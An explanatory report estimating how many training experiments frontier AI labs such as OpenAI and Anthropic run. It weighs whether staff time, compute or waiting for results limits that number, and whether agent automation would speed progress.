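# Human bandwidth and the number of experiments in AI research: what limits it, what automation could change, and whether more experiments bring faster progress

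## What an AI experiment is, and why people may limit how many are run

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, improve them largely by testing changes. When a researcher suspects that a change to the training data, the network or the training procedure would give a better model, the lab finds out by training smaller models with and without the change. An *experiment* here is a training, fine-tuning or evaluation run done to learn whether a change helps, rather than to produce a model for release. The *final training run* produces the weights (the numbers that make up the network) of a released model.

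Until recently, people did nearly all the work around these runs, from thinking them up and writing the code to starting the jobs, watching them and judging the results. AI agents, which are language models that can write and run code and act on the output, now do a growing share of this work. This has led to the argument that if staff time limits the number of experiments, agents could multiply that number and models would improve faster. Whether agents would have this effect depends on what an experiment involves and how the time is spent.

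### How labs make a model

Labs make a language model in two broad stages. In *pretraining*, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. In *post-training*, the lab turns that predictor into something people can use by fine-tuning it on example answers and then applying reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The research institute Epoch AI cautions in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) that real pipelines are much more complicated.

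Frontier labs publish little about the decisions behind their models, so a small open model serves better as an example. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how a team at the company built SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 11 trillion tokens of text. The team had to choose an architecture, a mixture of data, an optimiser and a learning rate, among other things. It could settle few of these choices by reasoning alone, and its rule was to test every change before adopting it. For instance, training on scientific papers from the arXiv preprint server does little for small models and can even make them worse, although the papers look like ideal training text.

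### Kinds of experiment, and their sizes

The most common test is the *ablation*, in which researchers change one thing, hold everything else fixed, and compare the results. In one ablation for Hugging Face's *SmolLM3*, the team compared the standard design for attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, with a design that needs much less memory when the model is in use. The second design performed as well as the standard one, so the team used it in the final model.

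An ablation has to use little compute. A lab can train the full-size model on far fewer tokens, as the SmolLM3 team did here with 100 billion instead of 11 trillion. Or it can train a *proxy*, a small model that stands in for the large one. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model with 1 trillion parameters, ran some of their ablations on a model with 3 billion. Either way, the lab has to trust that the result will hold at full scale. In Hugging Face's experience, a lab can safely discard a change that hurts a small model, but a change that helps one still needs a longer run on a model closer to full scale.

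*Scaling runs* address this problem. The lab trains the same recipe at several sizes and fits a curve to the results, commonly of the form L = E + A·C^(−α), where L is the model's prediction error, C is the training compute, and E, A and α are fitted constants. The lab then extends the curve to forecast the full-size model's error. To compare two recipes, the lab fits a curve to each and checks whether the gap between the curves holds, widens or closes as C grows, which it cannot learn from a single small run.

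Some faults appear only when the real code runs on the real cluster. A *rehearsal run*, a shortened version of the planned training at or near full size, can reveal them early. The SmolLM3 team had to restart its main run after 1 trillion tokens because of an unexpected problem of scale. The restart and debugging used 46,080 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour), a sixth of what the main run used.

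*Post-training experiments* start from an existing network and vary the example answers, the practice tasks, the scoring or the reinforcement-learning algorithm. *Evaluations* run a model on test problems without training it. They are experiments themselves when the question is about a finished model, and researchers also use them to measure the results of all the other kinds. Prediction error alone can mislead. A model that trains on Wikipedia shows a lower error than one that trains on general web pages, but it may not be more capable, because the next word is easier to guess in Wikipedia.

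There are no standard terms for the size of experiments, so the working definitions here are relative to the lab's largest final training run. A *major experiment* uses at least 1% of that run's computing power, and a *near-frontier experiment* is a major experiment that uses at least 10%. For example, SmolLM3's main run took 276,480 GPU-hours, so the thresholds are roughly 2,800 and 28,000 GPU-hours. The team's standard architecture ablation, which trains a model with 1 billion parameters for a day and a half on eight GPUs, takes about 300 GPU-hours, or 0.1% of the main run. Even the full-size ablation on 100 billion tokens takes 0.9%, just short of a major experiment. The team ran more than 100 ablations, which took 115,200 GPU-hours in total, an average of at most about 0.4% of the main run each.

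The gap can be even wider at the frontier. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters times the number of tokens. Kimi K2 activates 32 billion parameters per token and its proxy activates 0.5 billion, so training the proxy on as many tokens as the full model would take only about 1.6% of the compute. A count of experiments that ignores size will therefore consist almost entirely of small ones.

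### One idea, from proposal to adoption

Epoch AI divides the work of an AI lab into six phases with more than sixty tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how agents have changed research at the company, lists the phases as decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. A new optimiser is a good example. The optimiser is the rule for adjusting a network's parameters based on its errors on each batch of text, so with a better one the network could reach the same capability with less training.

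To *decide* on an experiment, somebody has to believe in the idea and win staff and GPUs for it over other ideas. Machines contribute almost nothing at this stage. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers and engineers about their work before capable agents existed. Six of them stressed how much a project depends on this early thinking, though it took up little dedicated time.

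*Design.* The researcher turns the belief into a plan by choosing which existing optimiser to beat, at what model sizes, on how many tokens, and by what measure. Each optimiser works best at its own learning rate (the size of its steps), so a fair comparison requires trying several rates for each. If the researcher tries five rates for each of the two optimisers, and each run uses as much compute as the standard SmolLM3 ablation, the ten runs take about 3,000 GPU-hours, around 1% of the main run. Under the definitions above, this sweep counts as ten small experiments, not one major one, so the number of experiments depends on how one counts a sweep.

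In the *build* stage, the researcher writes the optimiser into the lab's training code and makes it work when many GPUs share the job. The machine runs short tests and returns errors. All eight of Owen's interviewees described engineering and debugging as time-consuming, and one expected about five rounds of debugging for a fairly complex method.

*Run.* This step is mostly computation on the cluster, which takes a day and a half per run in this example and much longer at larger sizes. People submit the jobs, check the error curves, and restart whatever crashes. Larger experiments take more of their attention. Interviewees who worked on small experiments barely mentioned running them as a task, while one who handled large ones kept a careful spreadsheet of training jobs.

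During analysis, evaluation programs produce the scores, and a person decides whether the new optimiser's lead is larger than the noise between runs, whether it holds at every size, and whether a bug explains it. When a result is odd, the researcher forms a new hypothesis and builds another test, so one experiment easily leads to several.

*Communicate.* The researcher writes up the result, colleagues look for flaws in it, and whoever controls the larger budgets decides whether to test the idea at a larger scale. If they approve it, the idea goes through another round of experiments, and the series may end with a rehearsal run before the optimiser is used in a final training run. OpenAI stresses that a failure at any step, from evaluation to integration into the core run, can delay the rest. Of the eight models with published recipes that Hugging Face compares, seven use the long-established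 AdamW optimiser and one, Kimi K2, uses MuonClip.

### Human bandwidth

*Human bandwidth* is how much work a lab's staff can do in a given time to devise, start, watch and interpret experiments and make decisions about them. *Auto-RecSys* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta on the models that choose what users see, measures a closely related quantity, the hands-on attention a researcher gives one idea between proposal and analysed result. The paper reports that without agents, an idea took hours to days of attention within a cycle that often lasted three to seven days. With Meta's agent system, it takes minutes, and the attention once needed for one idea is enough for more than a dozen. These are the developers' own estimates, and they are for recommendation models, not language models. Training takes as long as before.

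A little arithmetic shows how the quantity bears on the number of experiments. Let a lab have H hours of staff attention a week and C GPU-hours of *experiment compute*, the computing power it spends on experiments as distinct from final training runs, serving customers and running its own research agents (labs differ in how they split the total). If an average experiment takes h hours of attention and c GPU-hours, the lab can run at most

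min(H/h, C/c)

experiments a week. Take invented figures: 300 hours of attention at 10 hours per experiment allow 30 experiments, while the cluster has room for 100. Attention is then the *binding limit*, the input whose increase would raise the number while more of the other would not. If agents cut the attention per experiment to one hour, the staff could handle 300, but the lab would run 100, because computing power would now bind.

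Headcount is only one part of H/h. The Meta system let the same number of researchers handle more ideas, while a lab that hires may gain little if the new people spend their days in meetings or waiting for help with broken tools. Training a large model also does not necessarily take many people. Hugging Face thinks two or three people with enough computing power could now pretrain a model like Meta's Llama 3.

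*Research taste* is skill at choosing which experiments to run and which results to trust. It affects how much a lab learns from each experiment, while bandwidth affects how many experiments the lab can handle. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) introduces a benchmark that measures taste separately from the labour of carrying out experiments. The model or human expert under test only proposes experiments and interprets results, and the same coding agent implements every proposal on a single GPU. Someone who reaches an expert's score with half the expert's GPU time counts as having twice the taste. Taste defined this way multiplies experiment compute, so a lab with better taste could make faster progress without running more experiments.

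Jaffe and Sherburn note that their multiplier applies to experiments that run one after another. A longer series gives more chances to learn from one result before choosing the next test, whereas a larger cluster only allows more tests in each round. Waiting should therefore be counted separately from attention and compute, and the formula above leaves it out. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) documents an agent-run programme in which about 90% of the elapsed time went on queueing or training. Nobody has to be busy during those hours, but the next idea may depend on the result.

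### The argument in four premises

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has called researchers the bottleneck, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes a nearly complete case for that view. It argues that great ideas in AI arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. The pace then depends on how fast a lab can run experiments, how many at once and how soon the results come back. With agents, carrying out an experiment takes almost no human time, though it still takes computing power. OpenAI is more guarded. It expects the tasks that agents do worst to become the important bottlenecks, and it names compute as a further constraint that may grow in importance.

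Neither company sets the argument out step by step. It needs four premises.

1. *Labs run a limited number of experiments.* They have more ideas worth testing than runs in which to test them. This is false if labs already test nearly every idea that their researchers find promising.

2. *People's time is the binding limit.* The computers could take more work, but nobody has had time to design, build or judge the next run. This is false if finished designs sit in a queue for GPUs.

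3. *Automation removes that limit.* Agents take over so much of the cycle that the attention per experiment falls steeply. This is false if checking the agents takes as long as doing the work, or if some step that stays with people, such as the code review that Anthropic already describes as a bottleneck, holds the number where it was.

4. *More experiments bring faster capability gains.* The additional runs turn up improvements that survive in released models. This is false if the extra runs mostly test weaker ideas, or if cheap experiments say little about what works at frontier scale, a possibility that *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) raises.

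## How many experiments a frontier lab runs in a year

No frontier lab publishes how many experiments it runs in a year. OpenAI comes nearest with a measure of experiments per active experimenter, but that doesn't give the total. Spending is better documented. Leaked accounts, stock-market filings and disclosures from a few unusually open developers show how much labs spend on computing outside their final training runs. Dividing that amount by the cost of one experiment gives an upper limit on the number of experiments.

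A count of experiments means little without their size, because one experiment can cost $600 or $40 million. The standard ablation that Hugging Face ran for SmolLM3 takes about 300 GPU-hours, or $600 at $2 an hour, a typical price for renting an H100 (the Nvidia chip used as the unit in most of these estimates). OpenAI's 2024 experiment budget, about $4.5 billion, would have paid for 7.5 million such runs. It could instead have paid for about 112 runs at a tenth of the size of GPT-4.5, at about $40 million each. GPT-4.5 was the most expensive model that OpenAI trained for release in that period.

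### How labs divide their computing budgets

The $4.5 billion comes from Epoch AI, which pieced together OpenAI's 2024 budget from reports in The Information and The New York Times. The reports gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving users, and $1 billion for research computing. The last figure is amortised, meaning that OpenAI spread the cost over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it estimated that OpenAI actually spent $2 billion on research computing in 2024. Since nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates training from research, Epoch AI combined the two into $5 billion for research and development (R&D). Assuming four years instead would make the total $7 billion. The figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection.

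For the final runs, Epoch AI had to estimate from the outside. It put GPT-4.5's cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, the length of the run at 90 to 165 days, and the price at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Each pair of numbers marks the 10th and 90th percentiles. The middle of each range, on a logarithmic scale, gives

63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million.

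The other models OpenAI released around that time, such as GPT-4o and the video model Sora Turbo, add much less. The final runs together cost about $480 million, or 9.6% of spending on R&D computing, which leaves the $4.5 billion. That remainder paid for experiments, but also for synthetic data (training text that other models write), basic research, and models that OpenAI trained but never released. Epoch AI cannot split it further.

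One company in one year could be an exception. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, looked at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D computing bills when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. MiniMax spent $141 million in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai $216 million in the year to June 2025. The companies did not disclose what their final runs cost, so Denain and Wu estimated it from the amount of computation in each released model:

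cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

FLOP is the number of arithmetic operations in the run, and utilisation is the fraction of the chip's peak speed that the run achieves. Denain and Wu assumed utilisation of 15–35% for pretraining and lower values for reinforcement learning, and used the same range of prices as for OpenAI. They drew 50,000 random combinations of these inputs to see how much the answer could vary. Because a lab pays for a model some months before releasing it, they matched each company's spending to the models it released one quarter later.

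By this method, final runs took 22.6% of R&D computing at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. These estimates are very uncertain. MiniMax's result depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model that could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo family, final runs' share at MiniMax drops to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. Z.ai's disclosed bill omits hardware the company owns, so final runs may take an even smaller share there.

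All these shares are also shares of spending, not computation. A final run keeps its chips busy for weeks, but experiments crash, wait for each other and leave chips idle while somebody debugs. A dollar spent on experiments therefore buys less computation than a dollar spent on final training.

Denain and Wu had reason to expect that followers would need fewer experiments for each final run than labs at the frontier. A frontier lab has many plausible directions and must spend heavily to learn which of them work at scale. A follower can avoid many of the failures by reading papers, picking up rumours, training on the leading model's output, or just learning that something is possible. Followers can also build on open models. According to Hugging Face, Kimi K2's architecture started from that of DeepSeek-V3, and the first Qwen models started from Llama's.

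MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Z.ai does not fit it, because its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu acknowledge that three companies are too few to show whether the prediction holds.

### What open developers disclose

Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, is evidence against the prediction. Its largest model has 32 billion parameters, far below frontier scale, and its developers can learn from the whole open literature. Yet *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) found that development took 82.2% of the project's GPU-hours, or 6.85 million of 8.34 million. The paper counts searches for good training settings, failed runs, tests of data mixtures and ablations as development. Unlike the figures for the three companies, this one comes from measured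 GPU-hours.

Developers usually leave most of this out of the price they quote for a model. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) puts the cost of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at $2.75 million, based on 56 days on 1,024 H100s at $2 per GPU-hour. At the same rate, the 8.34 million GPU-hours for the whole model family would cost $16.7 million.

Morrison and colleagues also divide the hours by stage of training, which no frontier lab has done.

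| Stage of Olmo 3 | Development, GPU-hours | Development as share of the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2.79 million | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2.42 million | 97.5% |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 0.28 million | 92.9% |
| Preference optimisation | 0.07 million | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.30 million | 91.9% |

Mid-training is a late phase of pretraining on more carefully selected text, and preference optimisation teaches the model to favour the better of two answers. The final runs of these later stages are so short that the trials before them account for almost all the computing. In reinforcement learning, nearly two thirds of the development hours went to running the model to generate attempts at the practice tasks, and the rest went to adjusting the network.

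An earlier study by some of the same researchers put development at about 50% for models with a simpler pipeline. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the additional stages, each of which needs its own round of trials. The added stages can explain only part of the increase, because development takes 68.5% even of Olmo 3's pretraining, the stage the earlier models concentrated on.

The share was much lower for SmolLM3, where ablations, the restart and debugging took 161,280 GPU-hours, or 37% of the total. The comparison is not quite fair, because Hugging Face's account doesn't cover post-training, where Olmo 3's development share exceeds 90%. The SmolLM3 team also had a working recipe from its previous model. It advises others not to search every combination of settings.

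Some published studies do exactly such a search, and they give the largest counts on record. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained 3,700 language models from scratch at the Chinese company StepFun. They wanted to know how the best learning rate and the best batch size (the amount of text that the network processes between two adjustments) depend on the size of the model and the amount of data. For a single combination, 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, they trained 120 models that differed only in those two settings. Across all combinations, the best values followed two simple formulas:

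learning rate = 1.79 · N^(−0.713) · D^(0.307)

batch size = 0.58 · D^(0.571)

N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary, and D is the number of training tokens. For a model with a billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the formulas give a learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch of about 1.1 million tokens. In the test case, a model trained with the predicted settings came within 0.09% of the lowest prediction error found by the full search. A lab that trusts the formulas can calculate the settings instead of searching over 120 runs.

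The study used nearly a million GPU-hours, or about 270 per model, on H800s, a variant of the H100. At $2 per GPU-hour, all 3,700 runs would cost $2 million, or half a percent of the cost of GPT-4.5's final run. By the definitions used here, the whole study would count as half of one major experiment at OpenAI. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, which changed how labs divide computing power between larger models and more data, used just over 400 training runs.

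Large counts of this kind may become less common as researchers choose their runs more carefully. *Efficiently Estimating Optimal Hyperparameter Scaling Laws through Power-Law Entropy Search* (2026) replaces the fixed grid of runs with a program that selects each run because it is expected to reduce the uncertainty in the fitted formula the most per unit of computing. The program tends to choose small runs. In simulations and real training runs, it reached accurate formulas with less than a tenth of the computing the grid needed. A lab using this method could learn just as much from far fewer experiments, so the number of runs is a poor measure of what a lab has learned.

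### An estimate for OpenAI in 2024

Let E be the money a lab spends on experiments, F the cost of its largest final training run, and s the size of an experiment as a fraction of that run. The number of experiments of size s that the lab can afford is at most

N = E / (s · F).

For OpenAI in 2024, E is about $4.5 billion and F, rounded up, is $400 million. The third column below shows the formula's upper limits if the whole budget goes to experiments of one size. The last column splits the budget evenly among the three sizes, at $1.5 billion each.

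| Size relative to the final run | Cost of one experiment | Ceiling if all are this size | Number under an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $40 million | 112 | 37 |
| 1% | $4 million | 1,125 | 375 |
| 0.1% | $400,000 | 11,250 | 3,750 |

The even split would let OpenAI run about 4,160 experiments in the year. About 410 of them would be major experiments, slightly more than one a day, and 37 of those would be near-frontier experiments, one every ten days.

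Even the smallest experiment size in the table is large by the standards of open developers. At $2 an hour, $400,000 buys 200,000 GPU-hours, almost three quarters of SmolLM3's main training run. A 1% experiment would use nearly twice as many GPU-hours as pretraining the biggest Olmo 3 model, and a 10% experiment would use more than twice as many as the entire Olmo 3 project. OpenAI's researchers surely also ran very many tests below 0.1%, at little cost.

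SmolLM3 is the only model here with public figures for both the computing used on experiments and the rough number of experiments. Its ablations used 0.42 times as much computing as the main run, so the formula gives 42 ablations if each used 1% of the main run's computing, or 417 if each used 0.1%. The team ran more than 100, which is between the two. No count is available for Olmo 3, but its development took 6.5 times as many hours as its largest pretraining run. That is enough for at most 65 experiments if each took 10% of that run's hours, or 650 if each took 1%.

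The main uncertainty in the OpenAI estimate is the cost of GPT-4.5's training run. If the errors in cluster size, duration and price are independent, Epoch AI's ranges imply an 80% probability that the run cost between about $205 million and $750 million. The ceiling for 1% experiments would be 2,300 at the lower cost and 550 at the higher. The accounting assumption matters less. Spreading research costs over four years would raise the ceiling from 1,125 to about 1,600.

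Some of the money did not go to experiments at all. Olmo 3 gives some idea of the cost of synthetic data, because its developers generated the data on a separate supercomputer and counted that work separately. Judging by the emissions that Morrison and colleagues report, data generation used about a fifth of all the energy outside the final runs. The same proportion at OpenAI would reduce the experiment budget to $3.6 billion and the maximum number of 1% experiments to 900. There is no comparable figure for unreleased models, but a single abandoned model of GPT-4.5's size would cost as much as a hundred 1% experiments.

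Lower utilisation reduces the number further, because the size classes are defined by computing power and the budget is in dollars. If experiments achieve two thirds of the final run's utilisation, the same money buys two thirds as many experiments of a given size. Two thirds is a guess, since no frontier lab publishes the figure.

Doing the calculation in chip-hours avoids most of the assumptions about price. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's fleet at the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later. If the fleet grew at a steady rate, the company had about 1.9 billion H100-hours in 2024. R&D accounted for some 74% of that year's computing bill, so it used perhaps 1.4 billion of these hours. GPT-4.5's final run took about 185 million, using the same ranges as before, and the other released models took perhaps 40 million. The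 remainder is about 6.3 times the GPT-4.5 run, compared with 11.25 times in the dollar estimate. This lowers the ceiling to roughly 630 experiments that each use 1% of that run's compute. The two results may differ because of prices, idle chips or errors in the fleet estimate.

A working estimate is that OpenAI ran about 220 major experiments in 2024, some 20 of them near-frontier. This starts from the even split and the dollar figures, then subtracts a fifth for synthetic data and a third of the remainder for lower utilisation. The true numbers could easily be half or double these. The split between sizes is also arbitrary, and a lab that prefers small tests would run fewer major experiments but many more experiments in total.

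### Budgets for 2025 and 2026

The 2024 figures are out of date. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet of AI chips more than quadrupled in 2025, to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. OpenAI's budget for R&D computing grew more slowly, to a projected $9 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

Later evidence supports a figure of about that size. TechSpot reports, from accounts obtained by the journalist Ed Zitron, that OpenAI's total R&D expenses, which would normally include salaries, rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025. OpenAI paid $10.59 billion of the 2025 sum to Microsoft. Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* says this payment was most likely for training models. If so, $9 billion is somewhat low, especially as OpenAI also rents from other cloud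 companies.

The largest final run did not grow along with this budget. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took less computing to train than GPT-4.5, because new reinforcement learning methods achieved more with a smaller base model. Total development probably still cost more, since the new methods needed a lot of testing. With $9 billion for R&D, $500 million of it for final runs, OpenAI could afford at most about 210 experiments at 10% of the size of GPT-4.5's final run, 2,100 at 1% or 21,000 at 0.1%. These ceilings are nearly twice those for 2024. They would be higher still if measured against GPT-5's own final run, although OpenAI would not have run any more experiments. Comparing counts based on relative size across years can therefore mislead.

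Budgets for 2026 are easier to find than the cost of runs. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. R&D took about half of the 2025 budget. If it takes the same share in 2026 and a tenth of that goes to final training runs, about $22.5 billion remains for experiments and other R&D computing.

Anthropic's figures are more direct because the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that precedes a share sale, on October 26. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) calculates from it that computing for training, research and internal use cost at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.20 billion a year earlier. Epoch AI had estimated Anthropic's R&D computing for all of 2025 at $4.1 billion, based on press reports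 of a company projection. Doubling the half-year figure gives $11.9 billion for 2026, which is probably too low because spending is growing so fast. Subtracting a tenth for final runs, as for OpenAI, leaves $10.7 billion.

Neither company has disclosed the cost of its largest final run of 2026, so the table shows the maximum number of 1% experiments for three assumed costs. The lowest cost is close to Epoch AI's estimate of about $500 million for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. The maximum is a tenth as large for 10% experiments and ten times as large for 0.1% experiments.

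| Assumed cost of the largest final run | OpenAI, 2026 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 4,500 | 2,140 |
| $1 billion | 2,250 | 1,070 |
| $2 billion | 1,125 | 535 |

If the final run costs $2 billion, OpenAI's ceiling is the same as in 2024, because the ceiling depends only on the ratio of the experiment budget to the cost of the final run, and both would have grown fivefold. If it costs closer to $1 billion, an even split among the three sizes gives about 825 major experiments at OpenAI and 390 at Anthropic, before any deductions for synthetic data, unreleased models or lower utilisation.

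Anthropic's figure includes the cost of running Claude inside the company, and part of that cost is research inference by agents that write the code for experiments and analyse the results. Deducting it would hardly have mattered in 2024, but the amount may now be considerable. The filing describes computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not say how much of it these agents use.

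## What limits the number: staff time, computing power and waiting

The budgets above determine how many experiments a lab could pay for. To run that many, it also needs enough staff time to design, start and judge them, and results early enough to choose the next ones. The second premise of the argument is that staff time runs out before computing power does. That can be true of a lab's small experiments even if it is false of its large ones.

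### The limits as a formula

In one year, a lab can run at most

N = min(S · k, C / c)

experiments. This is the earlier formula for human bandwidth, with staff time in runs instead of hours: S is the number of researchers and k the number of runs that each can handle in a year. C is again the lab's experiment compute and c the GPU-hours per run.

In an example with invented figures, a lab has 500 researchers who can each handle 100 runs a year, about two a week, for a total of 50,000 runs. The lab also has 50,000 GPUs for experiments, which provide 50,000 × 8,760 hours = 438 million GPU-hours a year.

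| GPU-hours per run | Runs the staff can handle | Runs the GPUs have room for | Binding limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 438,000 | Staff time |
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 43,800 | Computing power |
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 4,380 | Computing power |

The two limits are equal at 8,760 GPU-hours per run, or one GPU for a year. If agents let each researcher handle ten times as many runs, the number of experiments at 1,000 GPU-hours per run would rise from 50,000 to 438,000, the most that the available computing power allows. At 10,000 GPU-hours per run, it would stay at 43,800 because the GPUs were already fully used.

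Real labs run large and small experiments side by side. Suppose the same lab, without agents, uses all its staff time to run 50,000 experiments and all its GPUs to supply 438 million GPU-hours. If x experiments take 1,000 GPU-hours each and y take 100,000, then x + y = 50,000 and 1,000x + 100,000y = 438 million, which gives about 46,100 small experiments and 3,900 large ones. With twice the staff, the lab could run 100,000 experiments, but only 3,400 of them would be large, because the additional small ones would take up GPU time. With twice the GPUs, it would still run 50,000, but 8,300 of them would be large. Staff time therefore limits the total number of experiments in this lab, while computing power limits how many of them can be large.

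The same comparison is possible for OpenAI, very roughly. The chip-hour estimate for 2024 allowed for about 630 experiments, each using 1% of the compute of GPT-4.5's final run. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, put its research staff at about 500 people in a podcast interview at the end of 2025, Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next*. If each of them could handle 100 such experiments a year, the staff could handle about eighty times as many as the GPUs could run. But large runs need more attention than small ones, so k is lower for them. Staff time would be the limit only if each of these experiments took more than about nine months of one researcher's work. That seems possible for a rehearsal run that occupies a whole team, but not for an ordinary scaling run.

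### Waiting for results

The formula leaves out the time a lab spends waiting for results. If each experiment starts t days after the one it builds on, a lab with L independent lines of work can run at most L · 365/t experiments a year. This limit becomes a third term in the minimum.

The standard SmolLM3 ablation takes a day and a half to run. If people need another day and a half to interpret the result and prepare the next run, one line of work can include about 120 successive experiments a year. If agents reduce the human part to an hour, it can include about 240. For runs that last 30 days, the same time saving adds only 5%. Splitting a run over more GPUs shortens it, up to the point where the GPUs spend much of their time exchanging data. A lab can also pursue more lines of work at once, but that doesn't increase the number of successive experiments in any one of them.

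The agent-run architecture programme described earlier would have finished only about 10% sooner if everything except queueing and training had taken no time. Part of the remaining time was spent queueing, which more GPUs would have reduced.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that it takes a long time to learn whether an algorithmic change really improved a model, and that current evidence on research automation leaves out this and other real-world bottlenecks. How much this delay slows a frontier lab is unknown. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, there is no direct evidence on how far time-intensive processes could hold back progress.

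*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* presents a thought experiment about a lab that gets the same total computing power as a current lab, but has fewer researchers and much less time to use it. Anyone who expects this lab to make much less algorithmic progress than the current one should, by the same reasoning, expect a lab with many fast automated researchers to make much more.

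Losses and gains need not be symmetrical, which weakens this reasoning. In the illustrative lab with runs of 10,000 GPU-hours, halving the staff would cut the number of experiments from 43,800 to 25,000, but doubling the staff would add none. The thought experiment also changes staff and time together, so it can't show which matters more.

### Signs of a shortage

Outsiders don't know how many runs a researcher can handle or how large the average run is, so they have to infer from other signs whether staff time or computing power is the limit. If researchers queue for GPUs, computing power is probably scarce, and at OpenAI they evidently do queue. Chen told Core Memory that every one to two months he and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, rank about 300 projects, partly to decide how to allocate computing power. He said that people try to make "backroom deals" for GPUs and that the hardest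 decisions are about projects OpenAI can't support for the moment.

By June 2026 OpenAI's leadership had taken firmer control of how computing power was allocated. Chen explained in Latent Space's *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026) that the company gives large blocks of it to a small number of bets, perhaps three to five from each research organisation. One organisation handles pretraining, another reinforcement learning, and a third alignment and post-training. Their managers also get flexible pools to assign to whatever they believe in.

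The shortage also affects products. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told investors that the company was "massively compute constrained" and regularly had to delay new features and models (Muppidi, *OpenAI to Spend $100 Billion on Backup Servers for AI Breakthroughs*). Researchers therefore compete with customers for the same chips.

However, a queue for GPUs doesn't prove that computing power limits useful research. Researchers who don't pay for GPUs themselves will ask for more than there are, even when the additional runs would teach them little. And while one team waits for 10,000 GPUs, small experiments elsewhere in the lab may be delayed because nobody has written the code.

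Idle GPUs would suggest that a lab is short of staff rather than computing power. One researcher interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) thought GPU use was already highly optimised, particularly for large experiments. But busy GPUs are only weak evidence that computing power is the limit, because a lab that is short of staff can fill them with larger or less useful experiments.

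If staff time has been the limit, experiments per person should rise as agents take over work. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter rose to its highest level in August 2026 since tracking began in January 2025. The increase is correlated with use of Codex, the company's coding agent. But OpenAI points out that its computing power grew a lot over the same period, so the figure doesn't show how much of the increase came from agents and how much from more GPUs.

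### What spending reveals

A lab's spending gives a more exact answer, assuming the lab obtains a given amount of research at the lowest possible cost. Each input's share of spending then equals its *elasticity*, the percentage by which research effort rises when that input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses this standard result from economics.

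If a dollar of GPU time brought more research than a dollar of salary, the lab would move money from salaries to GPU time. As it did so, extra GPU time would add less research and each remaining researcher would add more, until the last dollar spent on either bought the same amount of research. Cunningham and colleagues also measure research effort so that doubling every input doubles it, which means the average dollar buys as much research as the last one. If computing takes two thirds of the budget, 1% more computing costs 0.67% of the budget, so it adds 0.67% to research effort.

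The rule is harder to apply, because labs don't publish how they divide R&D spending between people, experiments and agents. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025 are compatible with this, since at most 45% of R&D expenses remained for staff and other costs if the payments to Microsoft all went to computing. With a salary share of one third, 10% more researchers would raise research effort by about 3%, and 10% more of all other inputs would raise it by about 7%. On these figures, neither staff nor computing power was in surplus, but computing power mattered more.

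The rule has limits of its own:

- It concerns research effort as a whole, of which the number of experiments is only one part.
- If a lab doesn't minimise costs, its spending shows only what its managers believe about the value of each input.
- It holds for small changes. What a tenfold increase in labour would do depends on the elasticity of substitution, that is, on how easily labour can replace computing power.
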